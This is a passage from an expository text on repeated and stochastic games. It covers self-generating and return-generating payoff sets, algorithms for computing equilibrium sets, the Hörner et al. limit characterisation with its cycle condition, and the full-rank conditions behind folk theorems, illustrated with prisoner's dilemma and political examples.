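At δ = 0.55 the players can't both cooperate at high stakes in any equilibrium in pure actions. Each would need an expected continuation payoff of 2(1 − δ)/δ, about 1.636, and the two together can expect at most 3. But this doesn't rule out cooperation altogether. With a public coin, a larger family is self-generating:

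- at stakes of 2, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1.8, 0) and (0, 1.8);
- at stakes of 1, the five-sided figure with corners (0, 0), (1.474, 0), (1.024, 0.9), (0.9, 1.024) and (0, 1.474).

To support (1.8, 0) at high stakes, player 2 cooperates alone. Player 2 loses a discounted 0.9 today and so must expect a continuation payoff of at least 1.636. The highest expected payoff available from the two sets is 1.637, the average of 1.8 and 1.474, which is just enough. At low stakes, a cooperating player needs an expected continuation payoff of only 0.818, and the two players' expected continuation payoffs can total up to 1.862, so both can cooperate. With expected continuation payoffs of (1.044, 0.818), mutual cooperation gives (1.024, 0.9), and cooperation by player 2 alone gives (1.474, 0). The other corners follow by exchanging the players.

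At high stakes, one player cooperates and the other repays the favour later. The players can expect up to 0.93 each from the next period on, compared with 1.5 from full cooperation. To find out whether a given payoff is an equilibrium payoff, one must therefore compute the largest fixed point, not just test one natural family.

At δ = 0.6, cooperation at high stakes beats defection by 0.1, which is 0.1/(1 − δ) = 0.25 in total payoffs, so the same strategies still work if δ falls slightly. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* defines a stronger form of self-generation in which incentives must hold with some slack of this kind in total payoffs.

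*On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium* (2026) applies the idea to groups of players who may deviate together, using sets of paths of play instead of sets of payoffs. A set supports a given path if, for every joint deviation, it contains a punishment path that leaves at least one member of the deviating group no better off than before.

### Return generation

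Fudenberg and Yamamoto work with a single payoff set instead of a family of sets. They split play at the next visit to the current state, rather than after one period as Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti do.

Fix a state s and a set W of payoffs for play that starts in s. Let T be the random number of periods until the state is next s, and let h be the public history up to that point. A public strategy profile and continuation payoffs w(h) in W support v if

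v = E[(1 − δ)(r₁ + δr₂ + … + δ^(T−1) r_T) + δ^T w(h)],

and if no player can gain by deviating at any point before the return, given w. If play never returns, the players simply collect their payoffs for ever. The set W is return-generating for s if the players can support every payoff in W in this way. As before, every payoff in a bounded return-generating set is a PPE payoff from s, and E_δ(s) is the largest such set. With a single state, play returns after every period, and return generation is the same as self-generation.

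In the game with changing stakes at δ = 0.6, the wait T for the next high-stakes period has no upper limit. Cooperation gives each player 1 per low-stakes period, and the average discounted payoff from these periods before high stakes return is 0.171. The average of δ^T is 3/7. The cooperative payoff v in the high-stakes state therefore satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.171 + (3/7)v, which again gives v = 1.7. For each player, the set {1.7, 0} is return-generating if players cooperate at low stakes unless somebody has defected, and the continuation payoff when high stakes return is 1.7 if nobody has defected and 0 otherwise.

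Using only one set requires a complete plan for the players until the return, which may take a long time. If the state is the date, it never returns, so the plan must cover the entire game and return generation gives no simplification. Fudenberg and Yamamoto prove their folk theorem using Markov strategies until the return, which are easier to handle but can't in general produce every equilibrium payoff.

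Hörner and colleagues instead look a fixed number of periods ahead. The game may be in any state at the end of such a block, so the continuation payoffs have to work from every possible ending state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that, for a given δ, this operation may not leave the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. In their example, a player alternates between a state that pays 1 and a state that pays 0. At δ = 0.9 the first state is worth 0.526 and the second 0.474. Play returns to the first state after two periods, and the equation v = 0.1 + 0.81v gives 0.526. But a block with an odd number of periods ends in the second state, where the correct continuation payoff is 0.474, not 0.526. The difference between the two states' values vanishes as players become very patient, which is why fixed blocks work in the limit.

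### Computing the sets

A computer can't store an arbitrary set, and the sets of equilibrium payoffs can collapse after a tiny change, as in the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 1/2. *Computing Equilibria of Dynamic Games* (Yeltekin, Cai and Judd, 2017) handles both problems by approximating each set from inside and outside. It extends Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin's 2003 method for repeated games to games with states. The paper assumes that players see all actions and use pure strategies, and that the current state and actions determine the next state. Players also have a public coin, which makes the sets convex.

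The outer approximation starts from sets that contain every possible payoff. For a given state, action profile a and list of weights λ on the players' payoffs, the computer looks for the continuation payoff w that maximises

λ · [(1 − δ) r(s, a) + δw],

where w must lie in the current approximation for the next state. For each player, conforming must pay at least as much as deviating and then receiving the worst payoff in the set for the state to which the deviation leads. All these conditions are linear in w, so this is a linear program. Solving it for every action profile and keeping the best result shows how far the new set extends in the direction λ. Repeating this for many directions gives a polygon that contains the new set.

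The inner approximation uses only payoffs the program has found and their averages. It must start from a self-generating family, which Yeltekin and colleagues find by shrinking the outer approximation slightly and checking whether the result is self-generating. Every payoff in the inner approximation is an equilibrium payoff, and every equilibrium payoff lies in the outer one, so the gap between them bounds the error.

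They apply the method to firms that choose how much to produce and how many machines to own, where a firm's machines limit its output. With two firms, up to three machines each, 91 output levels and 36 directions, each round needs more than 19 million linear programs. On 640 processor cores, the outer approximation took 82 rounds and 3.2 minutes, and the inner one took 65 rounds and 2.6 minutes. With three firms, up to two machines each and 61 output levels, each round needs almost a billion linear programs, and each approximation took about 40 minutes on 8,000 cores.

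At δ = 0.8 the firms can share the monopoly profit in the long run, with one machine each and a payoff of 8.4. On one equilibrium path to this outcome, the firms start with no machines, then briefly own five each and then four each. If investment is irreversible and each firm can own at most three machines, a firm with a large enough head start can remain a monopolist forever at δ = 0.4. If the firms are more patient (δ = 0.8), both eventually enter in every equilibrium.

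A different approach is to follow the corners of the sets. Abreu and Sannikov (2014, *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring*) proved that in a repeated game with two players, perfect monitoring, pure strategies and a public coin, the set of equilibrium payoffs has at most three times as many corners as the stage game has action profiles. For the prisoner's dilemma the bound is 12, and at δ = 1/2 the set has four corners.

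The algorithm in Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov's *A "Pencil-Sharpening" Algorithm for Two Player Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring* keeps one payoff for each state and moves these payoffs clockwise around the equilibrium payoff sets. Their *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring* (2020) combines two ways of updating payoffs. Where incentives are slack, it uses policy iteration, which fixes an action profile for each state and solves directly for the resulting payoffs. Where incentives bind, it uses value iteration, which updates payoffs one period at a time. This was much faster than existing methods in their preliminary simulations. They can also bound the amount of computation with two players, but with more players the equilibrium payoff sets can have infinitely many corners. Their supplement (2020) gives an example of this in a repeated game with three players and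 a single state.

The sets become much simpler if players can pay each other. In Goldlücke and Kranz (2015), *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*, players can make payments before they act in each period, and can burn money. The set of equilibrium payoffs in each state then consists of all payoffs that add up to at most some total U and give each player i at least some vᵢ. With n players, n + 1 numbers per state determine this set. On the equilibrium path, the players' actions depend only on the current state, and a player who deviates pays a fine or faces punishment. The method also works when players see only public signals of each other's actions.

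Payments can also make cooperation possible at lower discount factors. Goldlücke and Kranz consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 2 | −3, 6 |
| **Defect** | 5, −1 | 0, 1 |

If any defection leads to permanent defection, player 1 cooperates when δ ≥ 0.2, but player 2 gains more from defecting and needs δ ≥ 0.8. Now suppose that from the second period on, player 1 pays 3 to player 2 each period while both cooperate. At δ = 1/2, player 1 gets 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting, and player 2 gets 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 either way. The payment reduces player 1's incentive to cooperate, which was stronger than needed, and increases player 2's, so the lowest δ at which both cooperate falls from 0.8 to 1/2.

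Without payments, random changes of state make the sets harder to represent, because each new set is an average of several others and may have many more corners. *Value-Set Iteration* limits the number of corners by rounding the sets to a grid. It computes correlated equilibria, in which a coordinator privately recommends an action to each player in each period, and players see all actions afterwards. Because of the rounding, players may gain a small amount by disobeying. If no such gain is allowed, finding a result within a constant factor of the best equilibrium is NP-hard. The best equilibrium may also require irrational probabilities, and after rounding them the result may no longer be an equilibrium.

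For any fixed number of players, discount factor and accuracy, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game. But finding the best correlated equilibrium in Markov strategies is NP-hard, even when approximation is allowed. Letting strategies depend on the past makes the problem easier because one set of payoffs per state summarises everything the past can affect.

Finding every Markov equilibrium is also hard. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) studies a model in which two firms enter and leave a market. It looks for all the equilibria by running a search from thousands of starting points for each version of the model. Methods guaranteed to find every solution exist only for systems with special structure, such as polynomial equations.

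The time needed to compute the full sets depends mainly on the number of players and their patience. The time bound in *Value-Set Iteration* is polynomial in (1/(εη(1 − δ)))^(n + 1), where n is the number of players, ε is the accuracy and η is the tolerance. With two players, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this quantity 1,000 times larger. For very patient players, it is better to compute the limit of the sets directly.

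## Which payoffs remain possible as players become very patient?

For repeated games, Fudenberg and Levine (1994), in *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players*, gave an algorithm that computes the limit of the equilibrium set without using the discount factor. Hörner and colleagues (2011) extended it to stochastic games. The hard part was deciding how much a continuation payoff may change when the state changes.

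### One state

For each direction λ, the algorithm measures how far the set of equilibrium payoffs extends, meaning the highest weighted sum λ·v = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … of any payoff vector v in the set. With two players, λ = (1, 1) corresponds to their highest total payoff and λ = (−1, 0) to player 1's lowest payoff.

Fix a discount factor and let v be the equilibrium payoff with the highest λ·v. The players support v with a profile α today and a continuation payoff w(y) after each signal y. Each w(y) is also an equilibrium payoff, so λ·w(y) ≤ λ·v. Now replace the continuation payoffs with adjustments

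x(y) = δ/(1 − δ) · (w(y) − v).

An adjustment expresses a change in the continuation payoff in units of one period's payoff. At δ = 0.99, an adjustment of 1 raises the continuation payoff by about 0.01. In terms of x, the conditions on v are:

- v is a Nash equilibrium payoff of the one-period game in which the profile a pays r(a) + Σ_y p(y | a) x(y);
- λ·x(y) ≤ 0 for every signal y.

The discount factor no longer appears in the two conditions. Let k(λ) be the highest λ·v that meets both conditions for some choice of adjustments. At any discount factor, every equilibrium payoff lies in the intersection, over all directions λ, of the half-spaces λ·v ≤ k(λ). If this intersection has a nonempty interior, the set of equilibrium payoffs converges to it as δ approaches 1.

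In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, suppose the signal is good with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.5 if one defects and 0.1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 1. To deter this, each player's adjustment must be at least 1/(0.9 − 0.5) = 2.5 lower after a bad signal than after a good one. In the direction (1, 1), the two players' adjustments can't add up to more than 0 after either signal, so the best choice is 0 each after a good signal and −2.5 each after a bad one. Bad signals come a tenth of the time when both cooperate, so each player gets 1 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.75.

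No other action profile gives a higher total, so the players' payoffs can never sum to more than 1.5. Defecting for four periods after each bad signal already comes close to that total, yielding 0.72 each at δ = 0.99. The players can't avoid the loss by transferring payoff from one to the other, because a bad signal is equally likely whichever of them defected.

The algorithm is therefore useful where the folk theorem fails. *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* includes a partnership of this kind, and an investment game in which two competing capitalists may both lose if they merge their firms and split the profits.

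If the intersection has no interior, it can include payoffs that no equilibrium gives. For the three players who always get the same payoff, and never less than 1/4 in equilibrium, the algorithm gives every common payoff from 0 to 1, because it allows adjustments that treat the players differently even though their payoffs can never differ. Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi (2007), in *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient*, solve this by running the algorithm again with all continuation payoffs confined to the line where the three players' payoffs are equal. The second run gives the correct range, from 1/4 to 1. Each further run lowers the dimension of the set, so the procedure always ends.

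The same method gives the payoffs players can achieve if they must always choose the same action as each other. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, as players become very patient, these are all the equal payoffs from 0 to 0.75, so the restriction doesn't lower the best equal payoff.

### Why the condition fails between states

With several states we can begin in the same way. For each state s, let v_s be the payoff in E_δ(s) with the highest λ·v_s, and let w_t(s, y) be the continuation payoffs that support it. Since w_t(s, y) belongs to the set for the next state t, we know that λ·w_t(s, y) ≤ λ·v_t. But the adjustment

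x_t(s, y) = δ/(1 − δ) · (w_t(s, y) − v_s)

compares w_t(s, y) with v_s, the best payoff from the current state. If t is a better state than s, λ·x_t(s, y) can be positive.

Forbidding positive adjustments gives the wrong payoff for the single player who alternates between a state that pays 1 and a state that pays 0. Let a be the adjustment on leaving the state that pays 1, and b the adjustment on leaving the other. The player's payoff v must satisfy v = 1 + a and v = 0 + b. If neither adjustment can be positive, then v ≤ 0, although the player's long-run payoff is 1/2. The correct adjustments approach a = −1/2 and b = 1/2 as δ approaches 1, and at δ = 0.9 they are −0.47 and 0.47.

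Positive adjustments must be limited in some other way, and Hörner and colleagues do this by adding them up over a cycle of states s₁, s₂, …, s_k that ends back at s₁. The sum of the adjustments is δ/(1 − δ) times

(w_{s₂} − v_{s₁}) + (w_{s₃} − v_{s₂}) + … + (w_{s₁} − v_{s_k}).

Each v appears exactly once, so we can rearrange the sum to pair each continuation payoff with the v of the state it leads to (w_{s₂} with v_{s₂}, w_{s₃} with v_{s₃}, and so on). Every pair contributes at most 0 in the direction λ. The adjustments therefore sum to at most 0 around every cycle, even though some are positive.

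In the alternating game this gives a + b ≤ 0. Adding v = 1 + a and v = b gives 2v = 1 + a + b ≤ 1, so v ≤ 1/2. In the opposite direction, λ = −1, the condition becomes a + b ≥ 0, which gives v ≥ 1/2. The only possible payoff is therefore 1/2.

### The program and the theorem

The program P(λ) of Hörner and colleagues maximises λ·v over a payoff vector v and adjustments x_t(s, y) such that:

1. for every state s, v is a Nash equilibrium payoff of the one-period game in which the profile a pays r(s, a) + Σ_{t,y} p(t, y | s, a) x_t(s, y);
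2. for every set T of states, every permutation φ of T and every choice of a signal ψ(s) for each s in T, λ · Σ_{s∈T} x_{φ(s)}(s, ψ(s)) ≤ 0.

A permutation divides T into separate cycles, so the second condition is the cycle condition. If play stays in the same state, this condition becomes λ·x_s(s, y) ≤ 0, as in a repeated game. The value of the program is k(λ), and H is the set of all v with λ·v ≤ k(λ) for every λ.

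The program requires the same v in every state, but the best payoffs v_s can differ between states at any δ below 1. To get a common v, we can set v to the payoff of the state with the lowest λ·v_s and add v − v_s to every adjustment from each state s. Because λ·(v − v_s) is never positive, this cannot raise the sums of adjustments around cycles in the direction λ.

There can be a great many cycles. Three states have 8, and ten states have 1,112,083, even before we count signals. But Hörner and colleagues also prove a fact that lets us replace the cycles with a much shorter list of conditions. The adjustments satisfy the cycle condition exactly when we can assign a number c(s) to each state such that

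λ·x_t(s, y) ≤ c(t) − c(s) for all s, t and y.

With ten states, this is 100 inequalities for each signal. In the alternating game, c is 1/2 higher for the state that pays 1.

k(λ) is finite because, over a long time, play enters each state as often as it leaves it, so the differences c(t) − c(s) average out to 0. The program's value therefore can't exceed the long-run weighted payoff of the profile the players use. It is lower when the players can't provide incentives without reducing the weighted sum.

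In the L/R game, the players provide incentives at no cost to their total, even if they see only the state. Suppose both always choose R, which gives (3/2, 3/2) in the long run. In state 1, let a be player 1's adjustment if play stays there and b the adjustment if it moves to state 2. Player 1 earns 0 from R, after which play stays with probability 9/10, and 1 from L, after which it stays with probability 1/10. The conditions for a payoff of 3/2 and indifference are therefore

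0.9a + 0.1b = 1.5 and 1 + 0.1a + 0.9b = 1.5.

The solution is a = 1.625 and b = 0.375. Player 2's adjustments are the opposite, −1.625 and −0.375, and player 2 gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 from the whole period. The two players' adjustments add up to 0, so the cycle condition holds in the direction (1, 1). At δ = 0.99, the larger adjustment transfers only about 0.016 of average discounted payoff from player 2 to player 1.

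*Recursive methods in Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Takahashi and colleagues, 2010) uses the same payoffs, but play stays in the current state with probability 1/3 after L and 2/3 after R. The state is now weaker evidence of the action, and the adjustments have to be further apart, at 2.5 and −0.5. The payoff (3/2, 3/2) is still possible in the limit.

The main theorem assumes that the distance between the equilibrium payoff sets E_δ(s) and E_δ(t) goes to 0 as δ approaches 1, for every pair of starting states s and t (Assumption A). It also assumes that H has a nonempty interior. Under these assumptions, E_δ(s) converges to H as δ approaches 1, for every starting state s.

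Assumption A concerns equilibrium payoffs, which usually aren't known in advance, so Hörner and colleagues give conditions on the game that imply it, such as irreducibility. The assumption also holds in games where players take turns.

Even without Assumption A, if H has an interior, it is the limit of the intersection of the sets E_δ(s) over all starting states, that is, of the set of payoffs possible in equilibrium wherever play starts. In the game of keeping and sending, for example, player 2 can stay in state 2 forever and earn 1 each period. In the direction (0, −1), the cycle condition for staying in state 2 requires player 2's adjustment to be at least 0, so H contains no payoff below 1 for player 2. By the same argument in state 1, it contains no payoff below 1 for player 1. H is the triangle with corners (1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 4/3). The payoff (1, 0), an equilibrium payoff from state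 1, lies outside H because it is impossible from state 2.

In a repeated game, the equilibrium set lies inside the limit set at every discount factor. In a stochastic game, it can lie partly outside H. In the prisoner's dilemma with stakes of 1 or 2, each player can get 1.7 at δ = 0.6 if play starts at high stakes, but the average of the two players' payoffs in H is at most 1.5. The advantage of starting at high stakes disappears only in the limit as δ → 1.

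### Why the proof needs blocks of periods

The argument so far shows that payoffs possible from every starting state lie in H. The harder half of the proof shows that patient players can reach the payoffs in the interior of H. Let Z be a set with a smooth boundary in the interior of H, let z be a point on the boundary of Z, and let λ be the outward normal to Z at z. Since z is in the interior of H, the program has a solution (v, x) with λ·v > λ·z.

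In a repeated game, the players can use this solution to support z instead of v, with the continuation payoffs

w(y) = z + (1 − δ)/δ · [x(y) − (v − z)].

The incentives are the same as before. Since λ·x(y) ≤ 0, each w(y) lies further in than z by an amount of order 1 − δ. The adjustments also move w(y) sideways by an amount of order 1 − δ, but over that distance a smooth boundary curves away from its tangent only by an amount of order (1 − δ)². Every w(y) therefore lies in Z when δ is close enough to 1, so Z is self-generating.

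In a stochastic game, this fails for a single period because λ·x_t(s, y) can be positive. In the prisoner's dilemma with changing stakes, mutual cooperation gives the two players a total of 2 at low stakes and 4 at high stakes, and a long-run payoff of v = (1.5, 1.5). Their total adjustment is +2 when the stakes go up, −2 when they go down, and 0 when they stay the same. The target z = (1.4, 1.4) has a total 0.2 lower than that of v. If the stakes go up after the first period, the players' total continuation payoff rises by (2 − 0.2)(1 − δ)/δ, which puts the continuation payoff outside Z at every discount factor.

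Hörner and colleagues solve this by looking at blocks of n periods. The players follow the same Markov profile throughout the block and update the continuation payoff after each period with the formula above. Only the continuation payoff at the end of the block has to lie in Z.

In the example, the stakes can't go up twice without going down in between, so the rises and falls add up to at most 2 over a block of any length. The other term lowers the total by about 0.2 in every period. After 11 periods or more, the total is below the target whatever the stakes have been. In general, any path of states breaks up into complete cycles, whose adjustments add up to at most 0, and at most as many leftover steps as there are states. The leftover steps can add only a bounded amount, so one block length works at all high discount factors. Discounting within the block causes an error of only order (1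 − δ)², which is negligible.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto get the same cancellation by waiting until the state returns to where it started, which always completes a cycle. Their proof leads more directly to a folk theorem but doesn't describe the equilibrium payoffs when the folk theorem fails.

The theorem identifies which payoffs are possible but gives no simple strategies that achieve them. Hörner and colleagues write that they "still don't know how to construct equilibrium strategies" for their version of the L/R game. The strategies can also depend on δ, since the continuation payoffs do. Requiring a single profile to work at all high discount factors makes it hard to keep players indifferent between the actions they randomise over. According to *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025), this requirement therefore rules out more as monitoring gets worse, because mixed strategies then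 matter more.

### When actions do not affect the state

Suppose the players' actions affect only the signal, and the next state is drawn independently of both. Then H depends on the transition probabilities only through the long-run share of time spent in each state, not through how long each visit to a state lasts. This is easy to see when the folk theorem holds, because the long-run feasible payoffs and the floors depend only on those shares. Hörner and colleagues prove that it is true even when the folk theorem fails, and remark that a direct proof seems difficult.

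Suppose the stakes of the prisoner's dilemma stay at the same level from one period to the next with probability 0.9, instead of changing at random every period. Half the periods still have high stakes. To give each player 1.5 in both states, the adjustment when the stakes go up must now be 5 per player instead of 1, because low stakes rise with probability only 0.1 each period. The adjustment when they go down is −5, so the two still cancel.

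How long the stakes stay at each level does matter at a fixed discount factor. At δ = 0.55, a player will cooperate at high stakes only if the expected continuation payoff is at least 1.64. If the stakes are redrawn every period, full cooperation from tomorrow on is worth only 1.5. If they persist with probability 0.9, it is worth 1.82 when today's stakes are high, so the players can always cooperate.

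If the players instead see only the noisy signal, and its probabilities are the same at both levels of stakes, all the payoffs and the necessary adjustments are twice as large at high stakes. The highest equal payoff in the limit is 1.125, the average of 0.75 and 1.5, however long each level lasts. One can therefore analyse such a game as a repeated game in which the state is redrawn every period and each player chooses a plan with one action for every state.

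### One player

With a single player there are only two directions, up and down. In the upward direction, the payoff v can't exceed the long-run average of the plan the player follows. In the downward direction, v must be at least the long-run average of every plan, because the player could switch to any of them. Both programs therefore give the best long-run average v*, and H is the single point v*. H has no interior, but Hörner and colleagues show directly that the player's best payoff from every state converges to v* as the player becomes more patient.

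The cycle condition holds with equality here, so the adjustments take the form x_t − x_s, with one number x_s for each state. The program then becomes

v* + x_s = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ_t p(t | s, a) x_t].

This is the average-cost optimality equation, which operations researchers use for routing, inventory, scheduling and queueing problems. The relative value of state s, x_s, is the total advantage of starting there.

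In the example with three states, the solution is v* = 3/2 with x₁ = 0, x₂ = −3/2 and x₃ = 3/2. In state 1, action a leads to state 2 and gives 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, while b leads to state 3 and gives 0 + 3/2 = 3/2, so b is optimal. In state 3, the equation is 3/2 + 3/2 = 3 + 0. At δ = 0.9, subtracting the value of state 1 from the values of states 2 and 3 and dividing by 1 − δ gives −1.42 and 1.58, already close to x₂ and x₃.

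### Players who stay for one period

Some players in economic models care only about the present, such as a customer who buys once or a household too small to influence what the government does next. Fudenberg and Levine allowed for such short-run players in repeated games, and Hörner and colleagues do the same for stochastic games. The short-run players must choose a best reply to today's actions, while the adjustments still apply to the long-run players.

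In an example from Hörner and colleagues, two parties compete for power, and the state of the game is the party in office. Each of many households can produce one unit of output at cost c. The party in office either honours a tax rate τ or confiscates all the output, and the other party earns nothing. The party in office stays there with probability p_H if it honours the tax rate and with a lower probability p_L if it confiscates. Nobody sees the party's action directly.

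Let τ = 0.3, c = 0.35, p_H = 0.9 and p_L = 0.1. A household that produces gains 0.35 if the party honours the tax rate and loses 0.35 if it confiscates, so households produce if they expect the party to honour with probability at least 1/2. If the party honours and confiscates with equal probability, it earns 0.65 per period in office. If both parties do this, each is in office half the time and averages 0.325 per period in the long run.

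In equilibrium, neither party can earn this much. Consider party 1 in the direction (1, 0), and let a be its adjustment if it stays in office and b its adjustment if it loses office. While the households produce, the two actions are worth

honour: 0.3 + 0.9a + 0.1b,
confiscate: 1 + 0.1a + 0.9b.

The households produce only if the party sometimes honours, so honouring must be at least as good for the party as confiscating. This requires b to be at least 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 lower than a. Staying in office is a cycle of one state, so a can't be positive. Party 1 therefore gets at most 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.875 = 0.2125. A party that honours still loses office a tenth of the time, and losing office must be bad enough to deter confiscation. Randomising doesn't help, because a party that randomises is indifferent between the two actions and so gets no more than it would from honouring.

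The bound of 0.2125 is attainable, because party 1 can recover its loss when it returns to office. The limit of the set of equilibrium payoffs is the square in which each party gets between 0 and 0.2125. The bound doesn't depend on the cost c as long as c is below 0.7. If p_H is 0.73 or less, the bound falls to 0 and the limit is the single payoff pair (0, 0), because election results no longer reveal enough to keep the party honest.

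If everyone saw the party's action, each party could get up to 0.27. Party 1 earns this if it always honours the tax rate and is in office 90% of the time. It is in office that often because the other party confiscates whenever it gets in and so quickly loses power. With actions observed, a party that randomises could get a lower continuation payoff after a confiscation, whether or not it stays in office, so elections need not provide the incentive. This agrees with the finding in *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* that a long-run player's highest equilibrium payoff is usually greater if others see the actions it actually takes.

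### The shape of the limit set

The set H is an intersection of infinitely many half-spaces, one for each direction, so finding it in principle requires solving infinitely many programs. Hörner and colleagues describe the practical method as guess and check in their 2010 talk. *On the limit perfect public equilibrium payoff set* (Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille, 2014) gives a dual characterisation of the limit set, from which the folk theorems for public signals follow as corollaries.

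If players use only pure strategies, the limit set is a convex polytope, a shape with finitely many corners, because a finite game has only finitely many pure Markov profiles. For each profile, k(λ) has finitely many linear pieces, and each piece needs only finitely many half-spaces. If players can randomise, there are infinitely many profiles, and the limit set need not be a polytope, even in repeated games with two players.

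## How much must the public signals reveal?

Very patient players in the noisy prisoner's dilemma can get no more than 0.75 each. A bad signal is equally likely whichever of them defected, so every punishment has to hurt both. In their 1994 folk theorem for repeated games, Fudenberg and colleagues exclude this kind of loss by requiring that a deviation by any player change the chances of the signals, and that deviations by two different players change them differently. The players can then punish one player and give what that player loses to another.

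### Transfers instead of joint punishment

Suppose the bad signal in the prisoner's dilemma comes in two kinds, A and B.

| Actions | Good | Bad A | Bad B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only player 1 defects | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The good signal is as likely as before. But after A the players can lower player 1's continuation payoff and raise player 2's by the same amount, and after B they can do the reverse. Measured in units of one period's payoff, a transfer of 2.5 is enough to offset the gain from defecting. A player who defects gains 1 today but raises the probability of losing 2.5 by 0.4, for an expected loss of 1. If both cooperate, the two transfers are equally likely and cancel out on average, so both players can get payoffs as close to 1 as they like if they are patient enough.

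The evidence can be weak. If player 1's defection led to A with probability 0.3 and to B with probability 0.2, and player 2's did the opposite, transfers of 10 would still deter both players. With only one kind of bad signal, though, no transfer can deter both. Player 2 receives whatever player 1 pays after a bad signal, so a transfer that deters player 1 from defecting encourages player 2 to defect.

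### The rank conditions

Given a possibly mixed profile α, the matrix Πᵢ(α₋ᵢ) for each player i has one row for each of i's actions and one column for each signal. The entry in row aᵢ and column y is p(y | aᵢ, α₋ᵢ), the probability of signal y if i plays aᵢ and the others play α₋ᵢ.

- The profile has individual full rank for player i if Πᵢ(α₋ᵢ) has rank |Aᵢ|, the number of i's actions. No row is then a weighted sum of the others.
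- It has pairwise full rank for players i and j if the matrix that stacks Πᵢ(α₋ᵢ) on top of Πⱼ(α₋ⱼ) has rank |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ| − 1.

With individual full rank, the players can adjust i's continuation payoff so that the expected adjustment takes any value they choose for each of i's actions. They can therefore make i indifferent between all of those actions, as a mixed punishment requires. Pairwise full rank lets them do this for i and j at once while keeping the two players' adjustments in a fixed ratio, for example so that every gain to one is an equal loss to the other. The rank can't be higher than |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ| − 1, because averaging i's rows with the weights in αᵢ gives the signal probabilities under α, and so does averaging j's rows with the weights in αⱼ.

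For the signal with two kinds of bad news, the stacked matrix at mutual cooperation has the rows (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) for player 1, and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.05, 0.45) for player 2. Its rank is 3, as required. With the original signal, the rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) for both players, so the rank is only 2.

A matrix's rank cannot exceed its number of columns, so a game between two players needs at least three signals if each has two actions, and at least 19 if each has ten. In a counterexample by Radner, Myerson and Maskin, the members of a partnership remain inefficient however patient they are. The blog memo *fudenberg levine and maskin* (2010) notes that this result depends on having few public outcomes.

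Pairwise full rank need not hold at the profile the players want to use. Suppose a high, middle or low signal indicates that two, one or none of the players cooperated. The signal is correct with probability 0.8 and takes each wrong value with probability 0.1. If both players are supposed to cooperate for sure, a defection by either makes the middle signal more likely, and nobody can tell who defected.

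Now suppose player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects with probability 0.1. A defection by player 1 alone never makes the low signal more likely, but a defection by player 2 sometimes does, because player 1 may be defecting too. The players can set player 1's adjustment 1.4 lower after a middle signal than after a high one, and 27 higher after a low signal than after a middle one, with player 2's adjustment changing by the same amount in the opposite direction. Both players are then willing to follow these strategies, and their payoffs add up to 1.9. As player 1's probability of defecting approaches zero, the total approaches 2 and the adjustments grow without limit.

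If one mixed profile has pairwise full rank for a given pair of players, almost all mixed profiles do, because the rank can fall only where certain polynomials in the mixing probabilities are zero. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore need only one such profile for each pair to show that patient players can reach payoffs above those of a stage-game equilibrium. To extend the result down to the minmax payoffs, they also assume that every pure profile has individual full rank for every player. This matters because punishing a player may lower the other players' payoffs, so they need incentives to do it.

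For a pure profile, a weaker property called pairwise identifiability is enough, provided some adjustments make the profile incentive compatible. This property only requires the stacked matrix to have rank equal to the sum of the two separate ranks minus 1. Songzi Du found a mistake in the published proof, and the *Erratum* gives a new one using linear programming duality. If no transfers could deter players j and k from deviating, each would have a deviation such that the two deviations change the signal probabilities in the same way and have a positive total gain. Under pairwise identifiability, this is possible only if neither deviation changes the probabilities at all. But at least one of the deviations is profitable, and no adjustments could deter a profitable deviation that leaves the signal probabilities unchanged. This contradicts the assumption that some adjustments make the profile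 incentive compatible.

### The next state as evidence

In a stochastic game, the players see the next state as well as the signal, and both can depend on what they did. Hörner and colleagues therefore use matrices with one column for every combination of a next state t and a signal y. The entries are p(t, y | s, aᵢ, α₋ᵢ), so each state s has its own matrices. Their two conditions are:

- **F1.** In every state, every pure action profile has individual full rank for every player.
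- **F2.** In every state, and for every pair of players, some profile, possibly mixed, has pairwise full rank.

Let F* be the set of long-run payoffs that, from every starting state, are feasible and give each player at least their floor. Under F1 and F2, the set H from the program P(λ) equals F*. If the long-run feasible set and the floors are also the same for every starting state, and F* has a nonempty interior, then E_δ(s) converges to F* for every s as δ approaches 1. This is the folk theorem of Hörner and colleagues, which extends both Dutta's theorem and that of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin. In the game of keeping and sending, H still equals F* although the floors depend on the starting state.

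The proof splits the adjustments into two parts. For a direction λ, it starts with a plan that gives the highest weighted payoff and a first set of adjustments that only even out the differences between states. These adjustments satisfy the cycle condition but give nobody a reason to follow the plan. Full rank then provides a second set of adjustments that make every player indifferent between all actions and satisfy λ·x_t(s, y) = 0 for every next state and signal. Adding them leaves the λ-weighted sums around every cycle unchanged, so the incentives do not lower the weighted payoff. If the plan lacks pairwise full rank, a nearby mixed plan has it and gives almost the same payoffs.

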